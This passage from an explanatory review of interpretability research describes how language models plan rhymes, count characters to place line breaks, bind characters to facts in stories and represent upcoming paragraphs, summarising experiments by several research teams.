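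A head's output at the line break might also carry information from elsewhere, so the researchers added a stricter test. First, they changed only the last word and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Then they ran the original prompt with only these outputs inserted. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads and the MLP layers had no effect. The 90% is only a rough estimate because it is based on five pairs of prompts.

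Ma and Rui also repeated the experiment using steering, with ten rhymes and far more prompts. Steering Gemma-3 27B at the line break in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Steering at the line break still had no effect on the two other large models. Results from two methods and two research teams therefore agree about Gemma-3 27B.

Experiments that change what is at the line break leave open whether the model normally uses the rhyme there or responds only when researchers put something there. To help answer this, Maar and colleagues blocked the same model's attention to the first line's last word, the line break or both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, but the second line led up to the rhyme best when they blocked neither. So the model seems to use the line break normally, with the last word as a second source.

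### A sound or a word

The five heads may copy only a reminder of the sound to match. In Haiku, the line break held features for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit". To look for something equally specific, Maar and colleagues steered two Gemma models at the line break, towards either "night" or "light". These words rhyme with each other, so a reminder of the sound couldn't favour one over the other.

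Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, so the larger model may store more than the rhyme's sound. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. But they tested the steering on only one first line. They also calculated it from a handful of first lines written to suggest one word or the other, so it may have carried a topic, such as darkness, rather than a specific word.

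Gemma2 9B also has a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". When a first line ends in a word like "light", the feature is active at that word and again at the line break that follows. It isn't active at the line break after the second line, when no rhyme is due, as we would expect if it represented the coming rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at line breaks, which fits the failure of steering there.

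### Looking back near the end of the line

A model that doesn't use the line break has to get the rhyme from the first line while it writes the second. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 14B does this. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry became active. These made attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark that a line is ending. The heads then copied the sound of "stayed" into the second line, and the features for that sound remained active until the model wrote "laid".

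To test this account, the researchers boosted the near-the-end features soon after the second line began. All but the smallest model then produced a rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes several in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed these features instead, the same models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before.

Gemma2 9B stores the rhyme at the line break, but there too it has most of its effect late in the line. Maar and colleagues steered the model at the line break and looked for the heads that carry the change to later words. Two stood out, head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31. The researchers then removed the steering and gave only these two heads the outputs they had produced under steering. They did this at the point in each line where the steered and unsteered versions part:

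| Original ending | Steered ending | Share of the effect from the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| every trick | sun and rain | 89% |
| in vain | quite sick | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% |
| the day and the night | the ages they sing | 66% |

The percentages refer to the scores of the first token in each ending. In the top row, for example, the heads raise "sun" relative to "every", and neither word rhymes with anything in the couplet. This is good evidence that the rhyme affects the words leading up to it, but it comes from only four couplets.

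The two heads attend to the last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they contribute significantly only at some positions, usually towards the end. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn the information into scores for particular words. In both Qwen and Gemma, the rhyme seems to guide the last few words of a line much more than the first few.

### Do the earlier words lead to the rhyme

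Maar and colleagues used regeneration to test for backward planning more widely. They took a finished second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed "trick" and the whole first line, and had the model supply a last word again. The remaining text did not show that the line came from a couplet about a brick house. If the model had originally written the line to lead to "-ick", it should still complete it with that rhyme unusually often.

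They did so in every model. The researchers estimated the chance level from how often the regenerated word belonged to one of the other rhymes. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Because the steered lines follow the same first lines as the ordinary ones, a shared topic between the first line and the rhyme is unlikely to fully explain the results.

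A model could still pass this test without planning if it wrote freely and ended each line as soon as a rhyming word fit. Its lines would then tend to stop where a rhyming word was already likely, and the test is always applied at the stopping point. The chance level doesn't correct for this.

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test. For each couplet, they had two versions of the second line, one that the model wrote normally and one that it wrote while they steered it towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each version, kept the couplet's first line, and steered the model towards the new rhyme again as it filled in the missing word. If the steered version had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often there than in the normal version. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both.

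The researchers also tried this without steering. The model gave the original rhyme nearly every time after the original wording and about 60% of the time after the steered wording. This difference may not show backward planning, because the researchers had selected couplets that the model rhymed successfully, so the rate for the original wording was bound to be high. They conclude that there is no strong backward planning, though the results for the 8- and 14-billion-weight models lean toward it.

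Maar and colleagues could object that this test hides small effects. The first line and the steering both supply a rhyme directly, so any contribution from the second line's wording is hard to see. Their own test removes both sources and leaves only the wording. Hanna and Ameisen could reply that a plan should make a noticeable difference when the model is actually writing, with the first line in view.

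The results are easier to reconcile if these models prepare for a rhyme only over the last few words. Such brief preparation could show up in the regeneration test but not in the other one. Hanna and Ameisen found features that may do this. In some couplets, a feature in Qwen-3 14B for saying "night" is active before the model writes "in the night". When they boosted this feature in a children's story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night".

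Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Even in the 14-billion-weight model, only about 10% of the steered stories contained the word, led up to it and stayed coherent. Haiku began comparing hunger to a starving rabbit several words before the rhyme, but neither study found Qwen regularly planning in that way.

### What model size explains

Larger models generally rhyme better, and most signs of planning grow with size too. Maar and colleagues found this across their measures, and Hanna and Ameisen found it within the Qwen-3 family, where forward planning developed before backward planning. They argue that backward planning is hard to learn because a model has to represent the coming word and also learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs between articles and couplets. Models may therefore learn simpler ways of predicting text first.

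But size doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma2 9B uses it, while Llama-3.1 70B, which has nearly eight times as many weights, doesn't. Something else about the Gemma models' design or training must matter, and Ma and Rui say they don't know what it is. It's also unclear whether using the line break makes a model better at planning. Maar and colleagues note that the two Gemma models do well on their measures but leave open whether the line break is the reason.

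Models further trained to be assistants rhyme better than their original versions of the same size and score higher on the planning measures. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on text it has written, may encourage planning more than ordinary next-token prediction does.

Jacopin warns against ranking models by how well steering works. Maar and colleagues multiplied the difference in activity between two rhymes by 1.5 in every model, but in his replication the length of that difference ranged from 4 in a small Llama model to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because the difference comes from each model's own activity, and part of the variation may reflect larger numbers in Gemma's residual stream. He also steered four-fifths of the way through the layers in every model, whereas the original study chose the best layer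 for each model and found that last-word steering typically worked in lower layers.

His warning applies to transcoders too. With the same method, the largest probability he could give an injected word was 0.85 in a Llama model and less than 0.00001 in two Qwen models that used a different set of transcoders. Within that set, the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model even responded more strongly than the 1.7-billion-weight one. A failure to find a plan with features may therefore reflect the transcoder as much as the model. Patching doesn't have this weakness, so the patching results for Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B are the best evidence that a large model can rhyme without storing the rhyme at the line break.

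## Counting characters and syllables to fit a line

A line of verse usually needs the right length as well as a rhyme. The lines of an English haiku traditionally have five, seven and five syllables, and a line of a sonnet usually has ten. To write such a line, a model needs a syllable count that isn't written in the text. Researchers have traced a similar count in detail for a simpler task, deciding where to break a line of prose.

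Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, with a line break wherever the next word would exceed it. To predict that break, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the limit, and the length of the next word. The text doesn't state the limit, and tokens don't include their character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. They rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model assigned high probability to the correct line breaks by the third line.

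### Why "aluminum" doesn't fit

One prompt has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its third line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called". Another version changes the atomic number from 13 to 50, so the next word is "tin".

| | "aluminum" | "tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | 42 | 42 |
| Space plus next word | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 51 | 46 |
| Correct next token | line break | "tin" |

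The model has to infer the limit from the two lines above. The first has 49 characters, so the limit is at least 49. The next line starts with "the", which would have brought the first line to 53, so the limit is at most 52. The second line doesn't narrow this down, so "aluminum" could still fit if the limit is 51 or 52. The model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues think it approximately uses the lengths of the earlier lines, but they don't claim that it works out these bounds.

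### A running count from token lengths

A token's embedding encodes how many characters the token has. Attention heads in the first two layers use these lengths to keep a running count of the characters in the line. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

For example, one head in the first layer attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line and writes a count of 5 to 20 characters. Further along, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its default estimate is 40 characters, or eight tokens of about five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long. If each word and the comma are one token each, the "aluminum" line has eight tokens, so the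 default would be close to the true count of 42.

Other heads switch over at different points in the line, and the sum of the heads' outputs is more accurate than any single output. The estimate from five heads in the first layer matches the true count with an *R*² of 0.93. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises the *R*² to 0.97.

The model represents the count with ten overlapping features. At "called", two are active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and one for 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. A continuous curve underlies the features and twists through six directions of the residual stream, somewhat like the number helix in GPT-J. If the counts lay on a straight line, neighbouring ones would be hard to tell apart, as with the numbers in GPT-J.

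### Comparing the count with the width

At each line break, a separate set of features records the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads then compare this width with the running count. The query at the current token carries the count, and the key at the previous line break carries the width. Each head's weights rotate the count curve relative to the width curve, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

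The idea is easiest to see on a single circle, though the real curves are more complicated. If each character turns the circle by an angle *w*, and the head adds an offset of *d* characters, the match between query and key is

cos(*w*(count + *d* − width))

This peaks when exactly *d* characters remain, whatever the line width, so the same head works for short and long lines. If the counts lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and that product would keep growing rather than peak near the limit.

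The measurements fit this account. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but afterward matching pairs reach almost 1. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

A single boundary head can give nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer. Their combined output separates distances that each head alone cannot distinguish.

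### Checking the length of the next word

The model still has to determine whether the next word fits in the remaining eight characters. Late in the network, a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit together activate a third feature, which raises the score of the line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features suppress the break when the word only just fits. As with "an" before "accountant", a word the model hasn't written yet affects the token before it.

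Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next token along independent directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary in three dimensions distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from wrong predictions of the next word.

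The model seems to check whether its most likely next word fits the line, rather than checking every possible word. A more thorough method would add the probability of every word that is too long to the probability of a line break. The researchers compared the model's predictions at line ends with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two didn't match in the way this method would require. They also haven't explained how the model handles a long word that takes several tokens.

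### Changing the count and misleading it

To check that the model uses this count, the researchers erased its six directions in an early layer. Predictions became much worse where a line break came next and changed little elsewhere. They then replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" line with the average activity for other counts. Changing only the six directions changed whether the model broke the line, as did changing the estimate of the characters remaining.

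The researchers could also cause errors by changing only the text. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker that programmers' tools use in lists of code changes, where it makes sense to count from the marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break properly.

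Most of the 180 two-character strings tested lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mainly code symbols such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence for the account, because the researchers found the weakness by studying the heads and then produced the error with ordinary input.

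### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on open-weight models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break where one was due, and how well a probe could read the running character count from the model's best layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Probe's *R*² |
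|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |

The count is about equally readable in the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts far more of the breaks. The smaller model may be worse at comparing the count with the limit or at guessing the next word. Size doesn't fully explain the differences between model families, since GPT-2-XL has more than three times as many weights as Pythia-410m but predicted only 19.7% of the breaks. T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more, particularly the amount of wrapped text in it.

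In the open models, probes could read the count best in layers 3 to 18, and never in the first two layers, where Claude 3.5 Haiku builds it. The probe results are correlational, so they don't show that open models use the same steps as Haiku.

### Syllables in haiku

A model could fit a line of verse in much the same way, using syllables instead of characters and taking the limit from the name of the form. Judged by their output, recent models are good at the best-known pattern, the 5-7-5 of haiku. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) reports that 91.7% of GPT-5's haiku and all of Gemini 2.5's had both a season word and this pattern, counted in morae, the short units of sound in Japanese verse. The samples may be small, since 11 poems out of 12 would give 91.7%. *HaikuS2S* (2026), which describes a system that answers in spoken haiku, reports that a language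 model wrote 500 haiku and only two were removed for breaking the pattern.

Correct haiku don't prove that a model counts, however. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) shows two haiku about prison that different models wrote from the same prompt. One opens with "Cold stone walls confine" and the other with "Cold steel walls confine", and both are 5-7-5. Among the 15 forms in the paper's collection of 1.1 million generated poems, haiku had the most words in common with each other. A model with a stock of ready-made five-syllable phrases could often get the pattern right without counting.

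Glaser (2025) argues in *TrochAIc* that this limits what models can do. Haiku are common online, so models have learned the 5-7-5 pattern, but he says they can't reliably write a 6-8-6 poem. Unfamiliar lengths are the right test because they show whether a model has a general method or has memorised a pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed the equivalent test for characters, adapting to every line width the researchers tried.

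Developers who need exact lengths count with ordinary code rather than relying on the model. *MultiVerse* (2026), a system for adapting song lyrics, uses Gemini 3 Flash to generate 15 versions of a line at a time and checks their syllables with code.

### Stress in iambic pentameter

Many sonnets also need stresses in particular places. In iambic pentameter, each line has ten positions, and the even ones are nominally stressed. Poets often leave some of these unstressed. In the made-up line "The river in the valley turns to ice", the fourth syllable, "in", is unstressed, as are the syllables on either side of it.

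Glaser used a program to mark the stresses in more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century pentameter and compared them with verse by GPT-4o. Three unstressed positions in a row appeared in 41% of the human lines and 5% of the lines in GPT-4o's unrhymed pentameter. Asking GPT-4o to vary the meter with reversed feet made them rarer.

Glaser sees this as a sign that models lack awareness of sound, and that their training and prompts pull them towards a few rigid rhythms. His results support the second point better. A model with no information about stress would be unlikely to write lines this regular, unless it was only reusing phrases with a regular beat. He also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. The trained model kept to ten syllables and varied where it paused, while the version he had only told to write like Milton kept pausing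 after the fourth syllable. So a modest amount of training loosened the rhythm.

Models have more trouble with stress and syllable weight in some other languages. Sanskrit verse requires heavy or light syllables in certain positions, and *Chandomitra* (2025) found that GPT-4o failed to satisfy the syllable count and the weights at the same time. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) tested eight models on Greek rhymes. All eight did worst on rhymes stressed on the third syllable from the end, and most scored below 22% on them.

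### No mechanism yet for syllables

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have traced how a language model keeps a running count of syllables or places stresses in a line, so it is unproven that models count syllables the way they count characters.

The closest evidence concerns single words. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained probes to predict the number of syllables in a word from a model's activity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best *R*² was 0.71, compared with about zero for random numbers. The probes did better when a word's tokens matched its syllables (0.94) than when the tokens cut across them (0.79). For example, splitting "musical" into "mus" and "ical" would cut across its syllables.

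When a word's tokens and syllables match exactly, a probe could get the syllable count from the number of tokens, with no information about sound. In BERT, an older model that adds each token's position to its embedding, the probe reached 0.999 on such words before the first layer. The 0.79 for mismatched words is better evidence that Llama represents syllables. But Liao and Shi describe most of their analysis as correlational, and they didn't change the syllable information to see whether the model's writing changed.

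A syllable counter would also have to be more exact than the early character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the model's second layer, a probe reading that count is typically off by about five characters. Later layers make the count more accurate. A small error in characters matters only when the next word nearly fills the line, but an error of one syllable breaks a haiku's pattern.

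## Keeping track of characters and coming paragraphs in a short story

A short story has to stay consistent. If a character fills a cup with coffee in one paragraph, she shouldn't drink beer from it in the next. A model can keep track of such details by relying on the text it has already written. A good story also builds toward later events, and for that the model may also need to represent what it is going to write, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the rhyme word "rabbit".

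Attention heads can copy from any part of the text so far, but copying from the right place is hard when a story has several characters and objects.

### Matching people to facts

A passage might read, "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." To say which city Bob lives in, a model can recall the capital of Thailand from its weights, but it must use the passage to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France. Researchers call this connection binding.

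Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use tags, which they call binding IDs. As the model reads the passage, it adds one tag to the activity at "Alice" and "France" and another to the activity at "Bob" and "Thailand". For the countries, this means:

activity at "France" = *f*(France) + *b*₁

activity at "Thailand" = *f*(Thailand) + *b*₂

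Here *f* gives the list of numbers for the country itself, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the tags for the first and second pair. The names have corresponding tags of their own. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

To test this in LLaMA-30b, an open model with about 30 billion weights, the researchers estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples. They added this difference to the activity at the first country and subtracted it from the activity at the second, which swaps the tags but leaves the countries alone. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the passage:

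| Change to the activity | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags swapped | 0% | 3% |
| People's tags swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size to the countries | 98% | 100% |

A model choosing at random between the two answers would be right about half the time, so a score near zero means that the model consistently gave Bob's answer for Alice and Alice's for Bob. Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, which would be surprising if the swaps had only damaged the activity.

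The model can use tags from one task in another. In passages with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's own tags with tags from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the questions about people and countries, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and 33% for guessing. When two tags were too similar, the model could no longer distinguish the pairs. The researchers also found one kind of question that the model answers by another method, so some tasks may not use tags at all.

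### One story, token by token

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story from the paper, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

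The model tags each character, object and drink by its order of appearance, so Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink. The tags then move through the network in these steps:

| Layers | Token | What the activity represents |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" | second character, second object |
| 33–38 | "coffee" | second drink, which belongs to the second character and second object |
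| By 34 | last token of the prompt | the question is about the second character and second object |
| 34–52 | last token of the prompt | the answer is the second drink |
| After 56 | last token of the prompt | coffee |

Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag. One copy stays next to the information and works like an address, and the other goes to the place where the model needs the information. An attention head there matches the two copies and retrieves the information. The model does this twice in the example, first using the tags for Carla and the cup to retrieve "second drink" and then using "second drink" to retrieve "coffee". This is useful because the model can't prepare every possible answer while it reads a story, but it can label the facts so that they are easy to find later.

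The researchers tested each step by activation patching on 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly. For the last two steps, they wrote a second version of each story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new. The answer to the same question is now the first drink. They copied the activity at the last token from the second version into the original, one layer at a time. When they copied the activity after layer 56, the model answered with the first drink from the second version in all 80 cases, so the activity there already contains the drink itself.

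Between layers 34 and 52, the same transplant made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both versions but is the first drink in the original story. The transplanted activity must therefore have represented something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the text it was processing. This is unusually clear evidence for an intermediate step, because few other explanations predict that particular wrong answer.

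To test the step at the drinks, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences without changing any words. They then copied the activity at "beer" from one version to "beer" in the other, and did the same for "coffee". Because the words matched, this changed only their tags. The model's answer switched to the other drink, most reliably when the copying was done in layers 33 to 38.

Changing the tags at the characters and objects also switched the answer, but only when the researchers held the activity at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies of each tag changed and still matched, so the answer stayed the same. The same thing happened when Feng and Steinhardt swapped both sets of tags.

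Feng and Steinhardt also altered the position information that attention heads use, so that the two names appeared to have changed places, and the model's answers stayed almost the same. This is consistent with tags that mean "first" and "second", because the model assigns the tags as it reads, and afterwards they are part of the activity, wherever the researchers place it.

### What Bob doesn't know

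The cup is opaque, and Bob didn't see Carla fill it. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown", which is the answer it was instructed to give in such cases. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer becomes "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues found a third lookback for this. Between layers 10 and 23, patching only the sentence about who can see whom could change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, patching only the question and the tokens after it could do the same. Between layers 23 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but both together did, as expected if the model has two copies of a tag by then and hasn't yet matched them.

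The researchers are less certain about what this lookback retrieves. It may be the tag of the character whom Bob is watching, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters. The stories also follow a fixed template, and the researchers examined only ones that the model got right, so the results give little evidence about how it fails. They do report that the model uses the same mechanism on a second set of stories, written by others.

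### When the cast grows

Tags that mark the order of appearance work well with two or three characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested up to 20 in lists of simple facts, using nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

A short example shows how they separated the possible methods. The original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second text into the original. The model's answer then depends on what that activity contains:

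| Content of the copied activity | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| The name in the question: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: pie | pie |

With 20 groups of items, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of a Gemma model with two billion weights. Many of the other answers matched none of the three methods and came from groups close to the indicated position. The model seems to represent middle positions only roughly, so the ninth group is hard to tell from the eighth or tenth. Part of the reason may be that similar tags cause confusion, as Feng and Steinhardt found.

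The models compensate by relying more on the name in the question and on the direct pointer to the answer. A model needs the pointer for questions such as "Who loves tea?" In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", and attention only carries information forward, so the activity at "Tim" can't include a label for tea. "Pie" in the table could also mean that the copied activity already contained the answer itself, but the researchers report a separate test that supports the pointer.

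A formula combining all three methods matched the models' probabilities with 95% agreement, and it also worked on much longer inputs with ordinary text between the facts. So a large cast weakens one way of keeping characters apart but doesn't necessarily cause mistakes. A story in which each character has a distinctive name should be easier for a model than one that refers to "the third guard" and "the fourth guard", because the model can distinguish the guards by almost nothing except their order.

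### Predicting the animal before the story continues

All of these mechanisms retrieve facts that are already in the text. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models also represent what they haven't written yet. It uses trained probes to try to predict six properties of a response from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. These properties include the response's length, the number of steps in a solution and whether the answer will be correct.

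One of the six is about stories. The model received the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence that introduces a new animal. For a story about a big car named Dependable, one model added a chatty parrot. The researchers kept only responses that used one of the model's four most frequent animals and didn't name it in the first two words. They included each animal equally often, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

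The probes did better than guessing on all six properties. Probes trained on one collection of stories also worked on another, though less well. Within each model family, the probes worked better on larger models. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes while the model was writing. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. They interpret this as an overall plan, followed by more local writing and then a clearer plan again. The late rise has a simpler explanation, because the words just before an animal often indicate which one is coming. The dip in the middle isn't evidence against a plan. In Haiku's couplet, the planned word was active at the line break and had its effect from there, and the model didn't need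 to keep it active at every later token.

When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their answers in advance, the estimates were much worse than the probe's. The models' activity contained information about the length that they didn't use in their estimates. Similarly, Haiku's explanation of how it adds didn't match its activity.

### Decoding without a plan

A probe can predict the animal without detecting a plan. If the first sentence mentions a pond, a frog or a duck is likely to follow, so a probe that detects only the pond will often be right. Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is an extreme case of this problem, since the model's output is easy to predict even though it doesn't plan.

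Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They used 1,000 first sentences and trained their probes only on the activity at the last token of the prompt, whereas Dong and colleagues had also included examples that broke off partway through the response. The probes still worked, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of a perfect 1 on Llama-3 8B in every layer but the first. On two of the Qwen-3 models they came close to 0.6, and on the others they scored below 0.5.

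Next they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activity at the first prompt's last token with the activity at the second's, in all layers at once. If this activity held the choice of animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. In every model, this happened less than 10% of the time, and the animal stayed the same over 70% of the time. Llama-3 8B was affected more than the others, but still within these limits.

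The models mostly didn't rely on what the probes had found at the end of the prompt. They could still use the first sentence, which the patch hadn't changed, to choose a suitable animal when they needed to name one. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a plan could have several parts, and that researchers would then have to change all of them to see a strong effect. Their test would therefore miss a plan spread over several tokens of the prompt.

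They also point out that the words before the animal don't indicate which animal is coming. In one response, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but a cat or a mouse could be small and curious too. Their definition of planning requires the planned word to shape the words that lead up to it, as "rabbit" shaped "like a starving". In these stories, a plan seems to have little to shape. Dong and colleagues themselves say it hasn't yet been shown whether the information affects what the model writes.

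### Reading the next paragraph at the paragraph break

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs from the activity of Llama 3.2 3B, a model with three billion weights, at the break before each paragraph. This break is comparable to the line break in a couplet.

They used two methods. In the first, they gave a copy of the model an empty prompt with only a paragraph break, inserted the saved activity at the break and let the copy write. In the second, they trained a linear map to turn the activity into a list of 1,024 numbers that a separate program can expand into text. They then measured how similar the results were in meaning to the paragraph that the model had really written:

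| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Model with an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Empty prompt with the saved activity | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt with the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the saved activity | 0.55 |
| Model with the whole text so far | 0.82 |

So the activity at the break gives about as much information about the coming paragraph as its first five tokens do. Most of this information concerns the subject. A language model judged 76% of the linear map's paragraphs to be at least in a related field, compared with 4% for the empty prompt, but only 3% shared moderately detailed content with the real paragraph. Inserting the activity into a copy of the model did worse on the subject (43%) but better on details (15%).

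Pochinkov and colleagues count information about a future paragraph as a plan if they can decode it before the model writes the paragraph, though they say this leaves the mechanism open. This isn't enough by Hanna and Ameisen's standard, and the empty-prompt baseline shows why, because it contains nothing about the subject of the text. If the text so far is about volcanoes, the next paragraph probably will be too, so activity that represents only the present subject would easily predict it better than an empty prompt. A fairer comparison would be with a guess based on the previous paragraph.

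The first method has an advantage over a probe because it shows that a copy of the model can use the saved activity to write a fitting paragraph. But the copy has only this activity to work from, while the original model can also look back at the whole text, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model needs the saved information.

Whole texts were harder to decode. The researchers used the model's activity right after the prompt to try to recover an outline of everything it was about to write. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. The prompts already stated a title and the topics to cover, so a matching subject is weak evidence of planning. The researchers suspect that such a small model doesn't plan whole texts.

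### When the next topic appears

In another experiment, the researchers asked for one paragraph about cleaning a house and a second about either a kidney disease or monster trucks. They then combined the activity at the paragraph break, taking some layers from one version and some from the other. The topic of the next paragraph depended mostly on which version layers 25 to 35 out of 42 came from, which suggests that the information about the topic comes from those layers.

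They also applied the first method to the tokens around the break in Gemma 2 9B, using 20 pairs of topics such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. The average similarity of the resulting texts to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as relatively short-sighted, since it seems to bring up the next topic only when about to use it.

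The method may exaggerate this pattern. Activity from the middle of a sentence about blockchain will make the copy continue with blockchain, even if the activity also contains information about the next paragraph. But if the pattern is real, it resembles a lookback more than a plan. When the request names monster trucks, the model can retrieve that topic from the prompt at the paragraph break, just as Llama retrieves "coffee" when a question calls for it. The model doesn't have to invent the topic or carry it through the first paragraph.

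### Ordinary prose and rhyming verse

Ma and Rui tested their probes on ordinary prose as well as rhymes, which gives the most direct comparison between prose and poetry. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and trained probes to predict the exact token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes in every layer of all three models did about as well as a baseline that uses only how common each token is. The rhyming word in a couplet is also about eight tokens past the line break on average, but the probes did much better there.

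Ma and Rui use this to show that models don't routinely store their future words. Their result doesn't rule out plans for stories, because such a plan is unlikely to specify the eighth word from now. It might specify that the dog comes home, which a model can express in many ways. A probe for exact tokens would miss that plan, as well as the general subject that Pochinkov and colleagues decoded. Together, the two results suggest that a model's activity in prose contains a rough idea of what comes next, but few of the exact words.

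The evidence for a stored plan of a story is much weaker than the evidence for a planned rhyme. Replacing the activity at the line break in a single layer of Gemma-3 27B produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of lines, while replacing the activity at the end of a story prompt in every layer produced the new animal less than 10% of the time. In Haiku, changing the planned word also changed the words before it. None of the story experiments showed a similar effect over more than a short phrase. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the story experiments used smaller models, and most open models don't keep their rhymes at the line break.

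There is also less reason to expect a plan in a story than in a rhyming poem, because prose restricts the choice of words less. Almost any animal can run into a garage, and if a sentence goes in an unexpected direction, the next one can make sense of it. A model that has read many stories about lost dogs can bring the dog home at the end just by writing what usually happens next at each point.

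## Writing a story of many thousand words

The longest plans researchers have found inside language models reach the end of a line of verse or give a rough idea of the next paragraph. A novel has thousands of paragraphs, but a model can still write a novel because it can look back at what it has written and write down its plan.

### The text as memory

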